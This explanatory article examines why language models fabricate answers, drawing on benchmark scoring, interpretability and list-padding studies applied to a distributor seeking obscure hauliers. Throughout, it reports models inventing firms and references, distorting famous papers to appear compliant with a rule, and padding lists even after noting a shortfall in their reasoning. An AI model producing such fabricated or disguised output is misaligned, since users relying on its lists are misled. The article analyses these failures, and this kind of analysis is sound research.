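None of this explains why a model with a weak or missing fact answers instead of declining. In the test by Smith and colleagues, only one of 912 combinations of model and topic produced a refusal. Their prompt discouraged refusals by asking for ten references and no commentary. But models also answer when the prompt doesn't discourage refusals, and in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to how models are scored.

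Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a method that makes a model decline more often can appear to make the model worse.

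The effect is easy to see on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone, then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if each error costs one point |
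|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also makes nearly four times as many errors. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so the added instruction was enough to make a fairly cautious model reckless.

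A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Solving t = L/(1 + L) for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than t likely to be right. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for the middle case, which is a slip.)

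The distributor could set a threshold in the same way. If looking into a false firm costs three times as much as a real lead is worth, the tool should list only firms it is at least 75% likely to have right. A candidate with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under ordinary benchmark scoring, the same candidate would score +0.6, so the tool would list it.

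Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. With a penalty of one point per error, including the rule in the prompt raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question, so they were still far too confident even when told the penalty.

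In a test of one simple remedy, the model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. On the plain questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point per error, the remedy raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

Accuracy scoring indisputably rewards guessing, but it is harder to establish that scoring is what keeps models guessing. The experiments show that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a useful remedy. They don't show that developers have rejected such remedies for this reason, and they don't compare two models trained identically except for the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the plain questions, so developers can evidently produce cautious models while accuracy dominates the leaderboards. Scoring is probably a major cause, though the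 size of its effect is unknown. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than a blank whenever the search finds nothing clear.

### Names that look familiar

Models carry internal signals of whether they recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) identified such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, each active on only a few inputs. Some features were active on the names of athletes, films, cities and songs the model knew about, and others on names it didn't. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions about famous subjects, while strengthening a "known" feature made it answer questions about names it did not recognise.

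*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore answer wrongly when it recognises a name but knows little else about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. It apparently recognised his name well enough to suppress the default but could not recall a paper of his. Something similar could happen with the refrigerated-transport arm of a large logistics group if the model recognises the group's name but lacks details about the subsidiary.

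These findings apply most directly to questions that contain a name. The distributor's request for 15 firms contains only common words such as "refrigerated" and "transport", so there is no unfamiliar name to trigger the features for declining. The doubtful names appear only when the model writes its answer. These two studies don't settle whether the same features respond to a name that the model has just produced, and early enough to stop it.

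In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two scores that a model assigns just before it starts its answer. One is for the most likely token that would begin an ordinary answer, and the other is for the most likely token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference between them predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases. It also helped predict whether the question could be answered, with an average AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance) across ten open models and three sets of questions. However, it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% between models.

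They then traced the difference to particular components, typically about 5% of those in each network. Components in the earlier layers tended to promote answering, and those in later layers tended to suppress it, often too weakly. Amplifying the first kind tenfold almost eliminated cases where a model wrongly declined to answer. Amplifying the second kind, even a thousandfold, did little to stop a model from answering unanswerable questions.

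This pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default unless familiarity overrides that response. The studies used different models and different questions, so both accounts may be right. Nguyen and colleagues tested questions with no definite answer and reading passages that lacked the necessary information, not the names of obscure or invented firms. Their models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that a model answers only because it has no internal signal that information is missing. In many cases the signal is present but too weak to change the answer.

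### Knowing more and guessing more

If lacking a fact and answering anyway are separate problems, two models with equal knowledge could differ widely in how often they make things up. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures both problems with factual questions on subjects such as business, law, health and software. The current version of the test is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026.

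The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. In results for the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model therefore failed to get 32.8% of the questions right and answered 72.6% of those wrongly. That comes to 23.8% of all questions, which is still high but about a third of the hallucination rate.

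Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. This is the penalty rule above with a threshold of 50%. The table combines these results with older ones from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the net score.

| Model and date of results | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
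|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), October 2026 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

The October results come from a revised set of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but comparisons within each date are clear. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got the same share right, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to another tenth of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got 1.8 points more right than Claude Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong, so its net score was the same. In October, its share of correct answers was about nine points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

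A low hallucination rate doesn't imply much knowledge. On the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, but ranked far from the top for accuracy. A distributor choosing a tool would need to know both its share of right answers and its share of wrong ones on obscure hauliers, which a general test like this doesn't cover.

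## What happens when the well-known answers are excluded?

An exclusion filter can make invented names far more common in a model's answers without changing what the model knows. Suppose the distributor asks a model without a search tool for one refrigerated-transport firm. The model puts 90% of its probability on famous firms, 6% on obscure real ones and 4% on invented ones. If the distributor rules out the famous firms, only 10 points of probability are left, 4 of them on invented firms, so the invented share of answers rises from 4% to 40%.

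In general,

invented share after exclusion = invented probability ÷ (1 − excluded probability)

which here is 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.40. The ratio of invented names to obscure real ones is still 4 to 6, as it was before. The filter has only removed the true names that used to outnumber the inventions.

The share of invented names rises slowly at first and steeply at the end. Excluding real firms that hold half of the probability only doubles it, from 4% to 8%. Excluding the famous firms and half of the obscure ones raises it to 57%, and excluding every real firm leaves only invented names. The length of the list matters less than how much probability the model puts on the names in it. If the distributor's 22 firms held only 5% of the probability, excluding them would raise the invented share to just 4.2%. But the 22 are probably prominent firms, which a model tends to name first, so they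 probably hold more than that.

The formula holds only if the model follows the filter perfectly, rescales its remaining probabilities in proportion and always gives a name. None of this is guaranteed. A list of forbidden names in a prompt influences the model's output but doesn't make those names impossible to generate. If a tenth of the excluded probability survives as repeats of forbidden firms, the invented share is 4/19, or 21%. If the model follows the filter but declines half the time when it would otherwise have invented a name, the share is 20% of all responses. The 40% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and should not be read as a forecast.

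### Forbidding every earlier answer

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) ran an experiment close to this calculation. They asked ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, about a well-known member of one of six professions, such as chemist or poet. They used six formats for each profession, from naming someone to writing a short story, for a total of 36 prompts. They ran each prompt for 100 rounds. Each round was a new conversation in which the prompt listed everyone the model had already named and told it to choose someone else. The models had no search tool.

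Without the list, the models kept returning to a few famous people. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles on a physicist. On average, ten unrestricted answers to the same prompt contained about three different valid names. With the list, the models produced many more. The averages below are calculated from the results for each prompt, and the maximum is 100.

| Model | All 36 prompts | Prompts to name someone | Prompts for a short story |
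|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 95 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 77 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68 | 87 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 83 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 63 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 60 | 69 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56 | 81 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 50 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 31 | 60 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26 | 47 | 1 |

The middle column is closest to the distributor's request. A story can reasonably have a made-up hero, so the low figures in the last column may partly reflect fiction rather than false claims about the world. The size of the field also seems to matter. The models averaged 64 valid composers and 46 valid women philosophers, while the reference Wikipedia lists contain 4,983 composers and 316 women philosophers.

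Models stalled, adding no new name to the list, in 22% of rounds. They repeated a forbidden person in 17% of rounds and gave no identifiable person in 5%. Stalls became much more common in later rounds, and overall rates ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 42% for Qwen 3. When strong models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash stalled, they repeated a forbidden name about 80% to 97% of the time and seldom declined to give one.

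Those figures leave out rounds in which a model added a new but invalid name. Subtraction gives a rough count of these. On average, the models added a name in 78 of 100 rounds but ended with only 57 valid names, so about 21 of the added names were invalid or were variant spellings of earlier ones. (The study's main text describes the 22% as rounds without a new valid name, but the models would then have averaged 78 valid names.) The same subtraction gives about 7 for Gemini 3 Flash. At the other extreme, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid.

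The "invalid" category covers much more than invented names. When a name was not on the Wikipedia list, GPT-4o judged whether it belonged to a well-known person in the profession. It was told to reject anyone who was fictional, not well known or unfamiliar to it. Real people from the wrong profession also failed, as did Aristotle, whom Qwen 2.5 offered as a woman philosopher. These instructions will also lead the judge to reject many of the obscure real people that an exclusion filter is meant to find, so the invalid share is probably well above the share of inventions. Two of the researchers checked 50 outputs from this task and agreed with every automatic label, but five outputs per model are too few to show how the judge treated obscure names.

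The results support only part of the arithmetic. When their favourite names were excluded, the models gave less reliable ones, especially the small models. But Kirsten and colleagues don't report the invalid share round by round, so their figures can't show whether inventions become more common as the list grows. Gemini 3 Flash also produced 88 valid names from memory, far more than we would expect with a 40% invented share. It had hundreds or thousands of suitable people to choose from, though, whereas a country with 31 refrigerated-transport firms has none left after round 31.

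Asking for someone else worked about as well as the list, at least at first. When the researchers asked "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in one conversation, the models gave 8.2 different valid names on average, compared with 7.8 in the first ten rounds with the list. The Qwen models also gave fewer invalid names when asked this question. The list tended to push all ten models towards the same people. Together they produced 275 different valid names with the list and 511 with the follow-up question, so a distributor who gives several tools the same exclusion list may get mostly the same firms from each.

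### Excluding by description

A prompt that excludes answers by description can rule out much of what a model would otherwise have said, or very little. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked 22 models for lists of 100 leading physicists, then added conditions about who should be on them. They measured factuality as the share of names that matched an author in the American Physical Society's publication records. Among the gender conditions, factuality fell most when the prompt asked only for women, and it stayed high when the prompt asked only for men.

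The formula predicts this pattern. Physics has long been male-dominated, so asking for women excludes most of the famous names, while asking for men excludes few. However, some of the drop may not be due to invention. A real physicist who never published in the society's journals counts as an error, and a list that reaches beyond the most famous people may contain more such physicists. An invented person with a common name could also match a real author by chance.

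Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a similar effect with scholarly references. He asked ten models with no search access for either "seminal and foundational" or "recent and influential" works, then looked for each reference in three databases. He found no confirmed match for 55.0% of the seminal references and 74.1% of the recent ones. The share was higher for recent references in every model, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

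A request for recent work steers a model away from the classics and toward papers that had little time to appear in the training text. Either effect could explain the gap. The unmatched references also include distorted versions of real ones. Naser scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year, and required at least 80. A real title with both the authors and the year wrong would score 60 and count as hallucinated. The experiment is stronger evidence that the wording of a request affects reliability than that excluding well-known papers by itself causes models to invent references.

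### When the famous answers break the rule

When a condition excludes the well-known answers, a model can invent an answer, ignore the condition, or alter a famous answer until it seems to fit. Niimi (2026) separated these responses in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, which asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Much of the best-known work on these topics appeared at conferences, so the journal rule excluded many of the papers a model would name first.

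The models had no search tool. Each ran once with reasoning on, meaning it worked through intermediate steps before answering, and once with reasoning off (or, for Gemini, at its lowest setting). Students then searched Google Scholar for all 250 references from each condition. The last column is calculated from the others and covers real journal articles, including some with minor errors.

| Model and setting | Broke the journal rule | Distorted into a journal article | Fabricated | Real journal article |
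|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 74.8% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 13.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 66.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 26.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 49.2% |

(The 8.0% comes from the study's counts, 20 references out of 250. Its table of rates gives 8.8%, apparently by mistake.)

With little or no reasoning, both models mostly broke the exclusion rule and returned real conference papers and preprints, which were useless for the request but easy to recognise. Reasoning made the models follow the rule much more often, and distortion roughly doubled. Fabricated references doubled from 15 to 30 for Gemini 3 Flash and rose from 20 to 27 for GPT-5.2, though the second increase was small enough to be chance.

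Niimi correctly concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations of the rule with distortions that are harder to detect, but the main benefit of reasoning is that it finds more real journal articles. GPT-5.2 found 163 with reasoning and 31 without it, and Gemini 3 Flash found 123 and 53. Reasoning also produced more fabrications per list. But if a reader discards everything that is visibly a conference paper or preprint, and all the fabricated references looked like journal articles, reasoning lowers the fabricated share of what is left from 32% to 12% for GPT-5.2 and from 18% to 16% for Gemini 3 Flash.

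Distorted entries would be the harder problem for the distributor because they would pass an existence check. In one example, a reasoning model attributed a well-known NeurIPS forecasting paper to an IEEE journal and gave a volume and page numbers. The business equivalent would be a famous haulier listed with an understated fleet size to satisfy "no well-known firms".

The fabricated references were often generic. Of the 57 that the models produced with reasoning, 25 were survey papers and 19 cited IEEE journals. Niimi calls this choice strategically advantageous, because a broad journal could plausibly publish a survey on almost any topic. But he didn't examine the models' reasoning. A simpler explanation is that titles made of a topic and the word "survey" are common in the training text, so a model is likely to generate one when it can't recall a particular paper.

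Every run included the journal rule, so it is hard to say how much of the fabrication the rule caused. The prompt also required ten articles with every field filled in, so a model couldn't return nine articles or omit a page number without breaking the instructions. A fixed count can lead models to invent articles by itself, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the journal rule.

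### The theory of breadth and validity

A model that names only famous firms makes few mistakes but doesn't help the distributor. Theorists describe this as a tension between validity (producing only correct outputs) and breadth (covering the full range of correct outputs). Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study it as a game. An opponent secretly picks one set from a known list of infinite sets and reveals its members one by one. After each one, an algorithm must produce a member that the opponent hasn't revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether its answers are right.

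They proved that for any countable list of candidates, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. But their algorithm does this by continually narrowing the range it draws from, so its outputs may come from only a small part of the true set.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why caution reduces breadth. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers, including negative ones, and every set of the form "−s and everything above it". The opponent has revealed the numbers from −3 to 10. The algorithm can safely answer 11, because every candidate that fits those numbers contains it. But −4 could be wrong, because the true set might start at −3. If the opponent later reveals −4, the same is true of −5. An algorithm that always counts upwards makes no mistakes but never produces a new negative number.

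Suppose a user asks for a new number below zero. That rules out all the safe answers and leaves only risky guesses. The original game has no such user, but the comparison suggests that exclusions are difficult for a model because they move the request to the part of the subject where the examples help least in telling true answers from false ones.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that full breadth and full validity are often incompatible. In their version, the algorithm learns from random examples, and full breadth means it can produce every unseen member of the true set. The result applies whenever no algorithm could identify the true set among the candidates from examples alone, which is the case for most interesting collections. It covers any program that writes one token at a time, as language models do.

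The proof works by contradiction. If a generator had both properties, its possible outputs would be exactly the unseen members of the true set. If a program writes token by token, one can determine whether it could ever produce a given string. The generator would therefore provide a test for membership of the true set, and one could use that test to identify the set, which is impossible for these collections. Kalavasis and colleagues also found that an algorithm can achieve both properties for any countable collection if it sees examples labelled as not belonging to the true set.

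Later work makes the trade-off look milder, at least on average. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) showed that an algorithm can stay valid and still cover a positive fraction of the true set. The best guaranteed fraction is one half, because the algorithm gets no credit for repeating the opponent's examples, which may make up the other half. This fraction is an average taken from the start of a fixed ordering of the set. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the trade-off returns when breadth is measured locally, so coverage can be good on average and still have large gaps. A distributor who asks only about obscure firms could be asking about one of these gaps.

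Repetition can also hide errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, point out that an algorithm can have a low error rate across all its answers but a high one across its distinct answers, because it repeats the correct ones more often. Suppose a model names Einstein 90 times, six obscure physicists once each and four invented ones once each. Only 4% of its answers are invented, but forbidding repeats would reveal that 4 of its 11 distinct names (36%) are invented.

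These theorems don't give an error rate for any real system. They concern infinite sets and what happens after an unlimited number of examples, whereas a country has a finite number of hauliers. The impossibility result also rules out only perfection, so a model could still cover nearly every firm and make very few mistakes. The algorithm in the game can never check whether an answer belongs to the true set, but an agent with access to a complete company register can, and each failed search acts as a negative example. The theorems are more relevant to firms that no accessible register covers.

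### Exclusions when the agent can search

No published experiment seems to have given an agent with search a list of known names to avoid and then counted how many new ones it invented. In principle, search could remove most of the problem. In the earlier example, 6 points of probability are left on obscure real firms and 4 on invented ones. If the agent looks up each name and keeps 90% of the real firms but only 10% of the invented ones, the invented share falls from 40% to about 7% (0.4 out of 5.8). If it accepts firms with similar names as confirmation and so keeps half of the invented ones, the share is 27%. Search can also find firms that the model would never have named from memory, although a search engine may still return the excluded ones.

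The closest evidence comes from Espín-Noboa and Méndez, who repeated some of their physicist requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search turned on. Search alone hardly changed factuality, with a small improvement for Flash. In both models, adding a request for a more diverse list still made factuality lower than with search alone.

This still differs from the distributor's case, because the models had to fill a list of 100 names, and a name missing from the physics society's records could belong to a real person. Another condition asked for scholars with fewer than 1,000 citations, which is much like excluding well-known firms. But the combined test used only the diversity requests, so it doesn't show how search affects the results when a request excludes people for being prominent.

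## What happens when a request asks for more results than exist?

The distributor asked for 15 firms, but the exclusion list leaves only nine to find, so the request has six forced slots. In general, a request for k items when only n qualify has k − n forced slots. Each remaining firm that closes or is added to the exclusion list therefore adds another forced slot.

Asking for a fixed number of results leads to more invented names as the exclusion list grows. Suppose the first run finds all nine remaining firms and invents six names to reach 15. The distributor adds all 15 to the exclusion list and asks for 15 more. The list now holds 37 names, but the country has only 31 firms, so no real firms are left to fill the 15 new places. The second run still gives the distributor 15 plausible rows, as the first did.

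The earlier arithmetic about exclusions depends on the model always giving a name, and asking for a fixed number of results pushes it to do so. To reach that number, the model can invent a firm, repeat an earlier answer, return an excluded firm, or offer a real firm that doesn't qualify. Which of these it does seems to depend largely on the text in its context.

### Lists from memory

Models that answer from memory tend to give true answers first, then false ones, then repeats. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) wrote 95 trivia questions with at most 15 correct answers each and asked models for up to 25 answers. One prompt referred to 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The same order of answers appeared in every combination of model and dataset they tested, far too consistently to be due to chance.

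Small models mostly repeated themselves once they ran out of facts. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also more false ones. The researchers also asked about invented subjects, including a manga artist. False answers accounted for about 15% of the output from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones.

Even when the prompt didn't ask for a specific number of answers, the average number of false answers still rose from 2.9 to 6.2 between the smaller and larger models of one family. Nearly all chat models gave more false answers when told to list only facts they were sure of and then stop.

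These models are weak by current standards, and many were base models, which only continue text and often fail to end a list when they should. Some of the false answers were also not fabrications, such as purple, which is a real colour but not one of the Olympic rings. The experiment is good evidence that models keep listing answers after their knowledge runs out, but weaker evidence of how often those answers are invented entities.

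### Lists from a document

A research agent usually has pages to work from, so tests that supply a document are closer to its situation. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave models 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports, each containing zero to six items of the requested kind. They asked for one, three or five items. Every prompt included a schema, a template that lists the fields to fill in and can set a minimum number of list entries.

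In one example, the schema required at least three requests, but the email contained only one. The model returned that request, a sentence of background and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

The main test used eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For documents with fewer items than the schema or prompt specified, the middle column below gives the share of lists that had more items than the true count. The last column gives the share of true items missing from the lists, including lists for documents that had enough items.

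| What the model was given | Lists that were too long | True items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, plus a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

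Over a third of the lists were too long even when the models saw no count, because models often misjudge what qualifies. To exclude those errors, Barali and Paudel looked separately at the documents whose items each model had listed exactly right without a count. Showing a minimum made the models pad 35.2% of those lists, compared with 5.0% for a maximum. A minimum also added no entries when the document already had enough items. These controls strongly suggest that the extra padding is caused by requiring more entries than the document has items.

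No truthful list could both follow the prompt's instruction to list all the requests in the email and meet the schema's minimum of three entries. A model that returns three entries is arguably just following instructions, but Barali and Paudel decided in advance that a short list was correct. Anyone who disagrees can still accept their main measurement, how much longer the lists became when the schema included the minimum.

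Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. When shown a minimum, Qwen3.5-9B padded 43% to 47% of its lists with reasoning off and 81% to 83% with it on. A phrase search found mentions of the shortfall in the reasoning for nearly nine out of ten padded outputs, so the model apparently padded most of these lists after detecting the shortfall.

When a minimum was shown, 62.9% of the extra entries were real text from the document but of the wrong kind, such as the sign-off. Another 29.5% were invented, and the rest were true items split in two. The invented share is the least certain figure because it depends on an automatic matcher. A correction based on hand-labelled entries lowers it to 23.4%.

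This makes the padding hard to catch. Checking that each entry appears word for word in the document removed almost all the invented entries, but 46.6% of all the extra entries did appear there and passed the check.

For the distributor, this suggests that an agent with plenty of search results will fill many forced slots with firms like Lumsoe Trailers, which exist but don't carry freight. Checking that each firm exists won't remove them. The comparison is limited because each item in the experiment was a single piece of text, whereas a row about a company also needs a town, a fleet size and a web address, some of which a model may have to invent. The experiment also included no closed commercial models, although six larger or hosted open models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, padded in the same way.

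### When there is nothing to copy

A model can't pad with real text if the document has nothing relevant in it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on such cases. One was a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. When asked in ordinary prose how people had reacted, GPT-5.5 declined to say in 98% of trials. When a form required it to fill in the public's sentiment, it made up an answer in all 40 trials.

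Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. That is clearly right for GPT-5.5, but no other model changed so sharply. Eight of the nine open models already made things up in at least 82% of their prose answers, and the ninth did so in 65%, so the form could not raise their rates as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made things up slightly less often with the form (90%) than in prose (98%).

The type of field also mattered. In a second test, the form asked about a customer's call that nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed set of values, it invented one in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available. When the form required a minimum number of complaints, it invented entries in 3 of 20 trials. At least in this model, a minimum count may therefore cause less fabrication than a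 required field with no option for missing information.

That matters for company lists, because each row has fields to fill in. If the distributor's template requires every firm's fleet size to be "small", "medium" or "large", the agent may guess the size for a real haulier that has published nothing about its lorries. This guess would be a distortion rather than an invented firm.

### Remedies and what they cost

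The simplest remedy is to tell the model that a shorter list is acceptable. Barali and Paudel added the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." This cut the share of overlong lists from 55.4% to 31.0%, slightly below the rate when the prompt gave no count. But the share of true items missed rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. The line also failed to undo the effect of asking for too many items in four of the hosted models, including Kimi K3 and both DeepSeek models, so anyone using it should test it on their chosen model.

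Asking for "up to 15" is a weaker substitute because a stated maximum can still work as a target. In the experiment, "up to k" shortened lists on average, mostly by cutting very long ones, but it raised the share of lists that exceeded the true count from 34.5% to 42.7%.

Some software forces the model to meet the minimum by blocking any output that ends the list early. Allowing "N/A" as an entry lets the model fill the remaining places honestly. This reduced padding from 90.1% to 51.0%, but about half the lists still contained an entry that did not belong, and the two smallest models hardly used the option. Usman found a similar split between models. GPT-5.5 always answered "insufficient evidence" when given that option, while the nine open models had the same option but made up an answer in 60% to 100% of trials.

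A model can also refuse to fill in the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in all 40 social-media trials and explained why in prose. The refusal is honest, but a program that expects a completed form will treat it as an error. Usman calls this problem the refusal tax. In the customer-call test, Claude Opus 4.8 instead returned a short machine-readable message saying that the data was insufficient, which developers could write a program to handle.

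Asking again does the most harm. When a list has too few entries, many programs automatically send it back to the model with an error message saying so. When Barali and Paudel did this once for each short list, the share of lists with padding rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to about 78% for Kimi K3. A distributor who receives seven firms and replies "I asked for 15" is probably doing much the same thing.

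Padding can be better than missing true items. Lists with an enforced minimum missed only 8.6% of true items, the fewest of any condition. A distributor who can check firms easily and would lose a lot by missing one might reasonably prefer an overlong list. Otherwise, it is better to leave the number out, or state it as a maximum and explicitly allow a shorter list.

### Estimating how many are missing

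A short list is more useful if the agent can estimate how many results it has missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals they can't see all at once, and they solve it with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. Epidemiologists use the method to estimate how complete disease registers are, and *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to searches of the medical literature.

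For the distributor, two independent searches take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose a search of the transport register finds six qualifying firms, and a search of trade directories finds three, two of which are also in the register results. The register search therefore found two-thirds of the firms in the directory results. If it also found two-thirds of all qualifying firms, the total is 6 ÷ ⅔, or nine. The two searches found seven different firms, so about two are missing.

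The example happens to give the right answer, but such small numbers make the method very unstable. The estimate would be 18 with an overlap of one firm and six with an overlap of three. The table shows what happens when the searches are not independent or the lists contain invented names. The true number of qualifying firms is nine in every row.

| Case | First search | Second search | Found by both | Estimated total |
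|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches, real firms only | 6 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Second search draws on the same web pages as the first | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Each search adds four different invented names | 10 | 7 | 2 | 35 |
| Both searches add the same three invented names | 9 | 6 | 5 | 10.8 |

In the second row, the agent has found six firms and the estimated total is also six, so it would stop with three still missing. Even searches of different sources can overlap too much, because a firm with a good website is easier to find in all of them. Such estimates therefore tend to be too low for obscure subjects.

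Different invented names raise the estimate and keep the agent looking for firms that don't exist. The last row is the most misleading because the agent appears nearly finished, with ten distinct names out of an estimated 10.8, but three of the ten are fabrications that both searches seem to confirm. This could happen if the same model drew up both lists from memory. An agent should therefore check that each firm exists, qualifies and is not already listed under another name before it counts overlaps.

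### Repeating the same search

With more than two searches, an agent can use Chao's estimator:

estimated missing items = f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of items that turned up in exactly one search and f₂ is the number that turned up in exactly two. The formula relies on the same idea as the Good-Turing estimate, that many items seen only once imply many not seen at all. If two of the seven firms turned up once, one turned up twice and the other four more often, the formula gives 2² ÷ (2 × 1), or two missing firms. Statisticians treat the result as a lower bound.

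*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows that repeating one search many times does not make the searches independent. Żatuchin put each of 50 questions, such as which customer-management software is best for small businesses, to six AI systems 15 times, for a total of 4,500 answers. For Sonar, the only system with search turned on, the median ratio of companies found to the estimated total was 1.00, which suggests a complete list. Yet for 64% of the questions, Sonar named at least one company only once in 15 tries. In many of those cases, only one company appeared once and none appeared exactly twice, and the version of the estimation formula he used then gives an estimate of zero missing companies.

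Sonar named a median of eight companies per question, while the six systems together named 38.5. Even the best single system covered a median of only 83.1% of the combined list. Żatuchin did not check the names against an independent register, so some may be wrong. But the comparison shows that the 1.00 reflected what Sonar tends to say, not how many companies exist.

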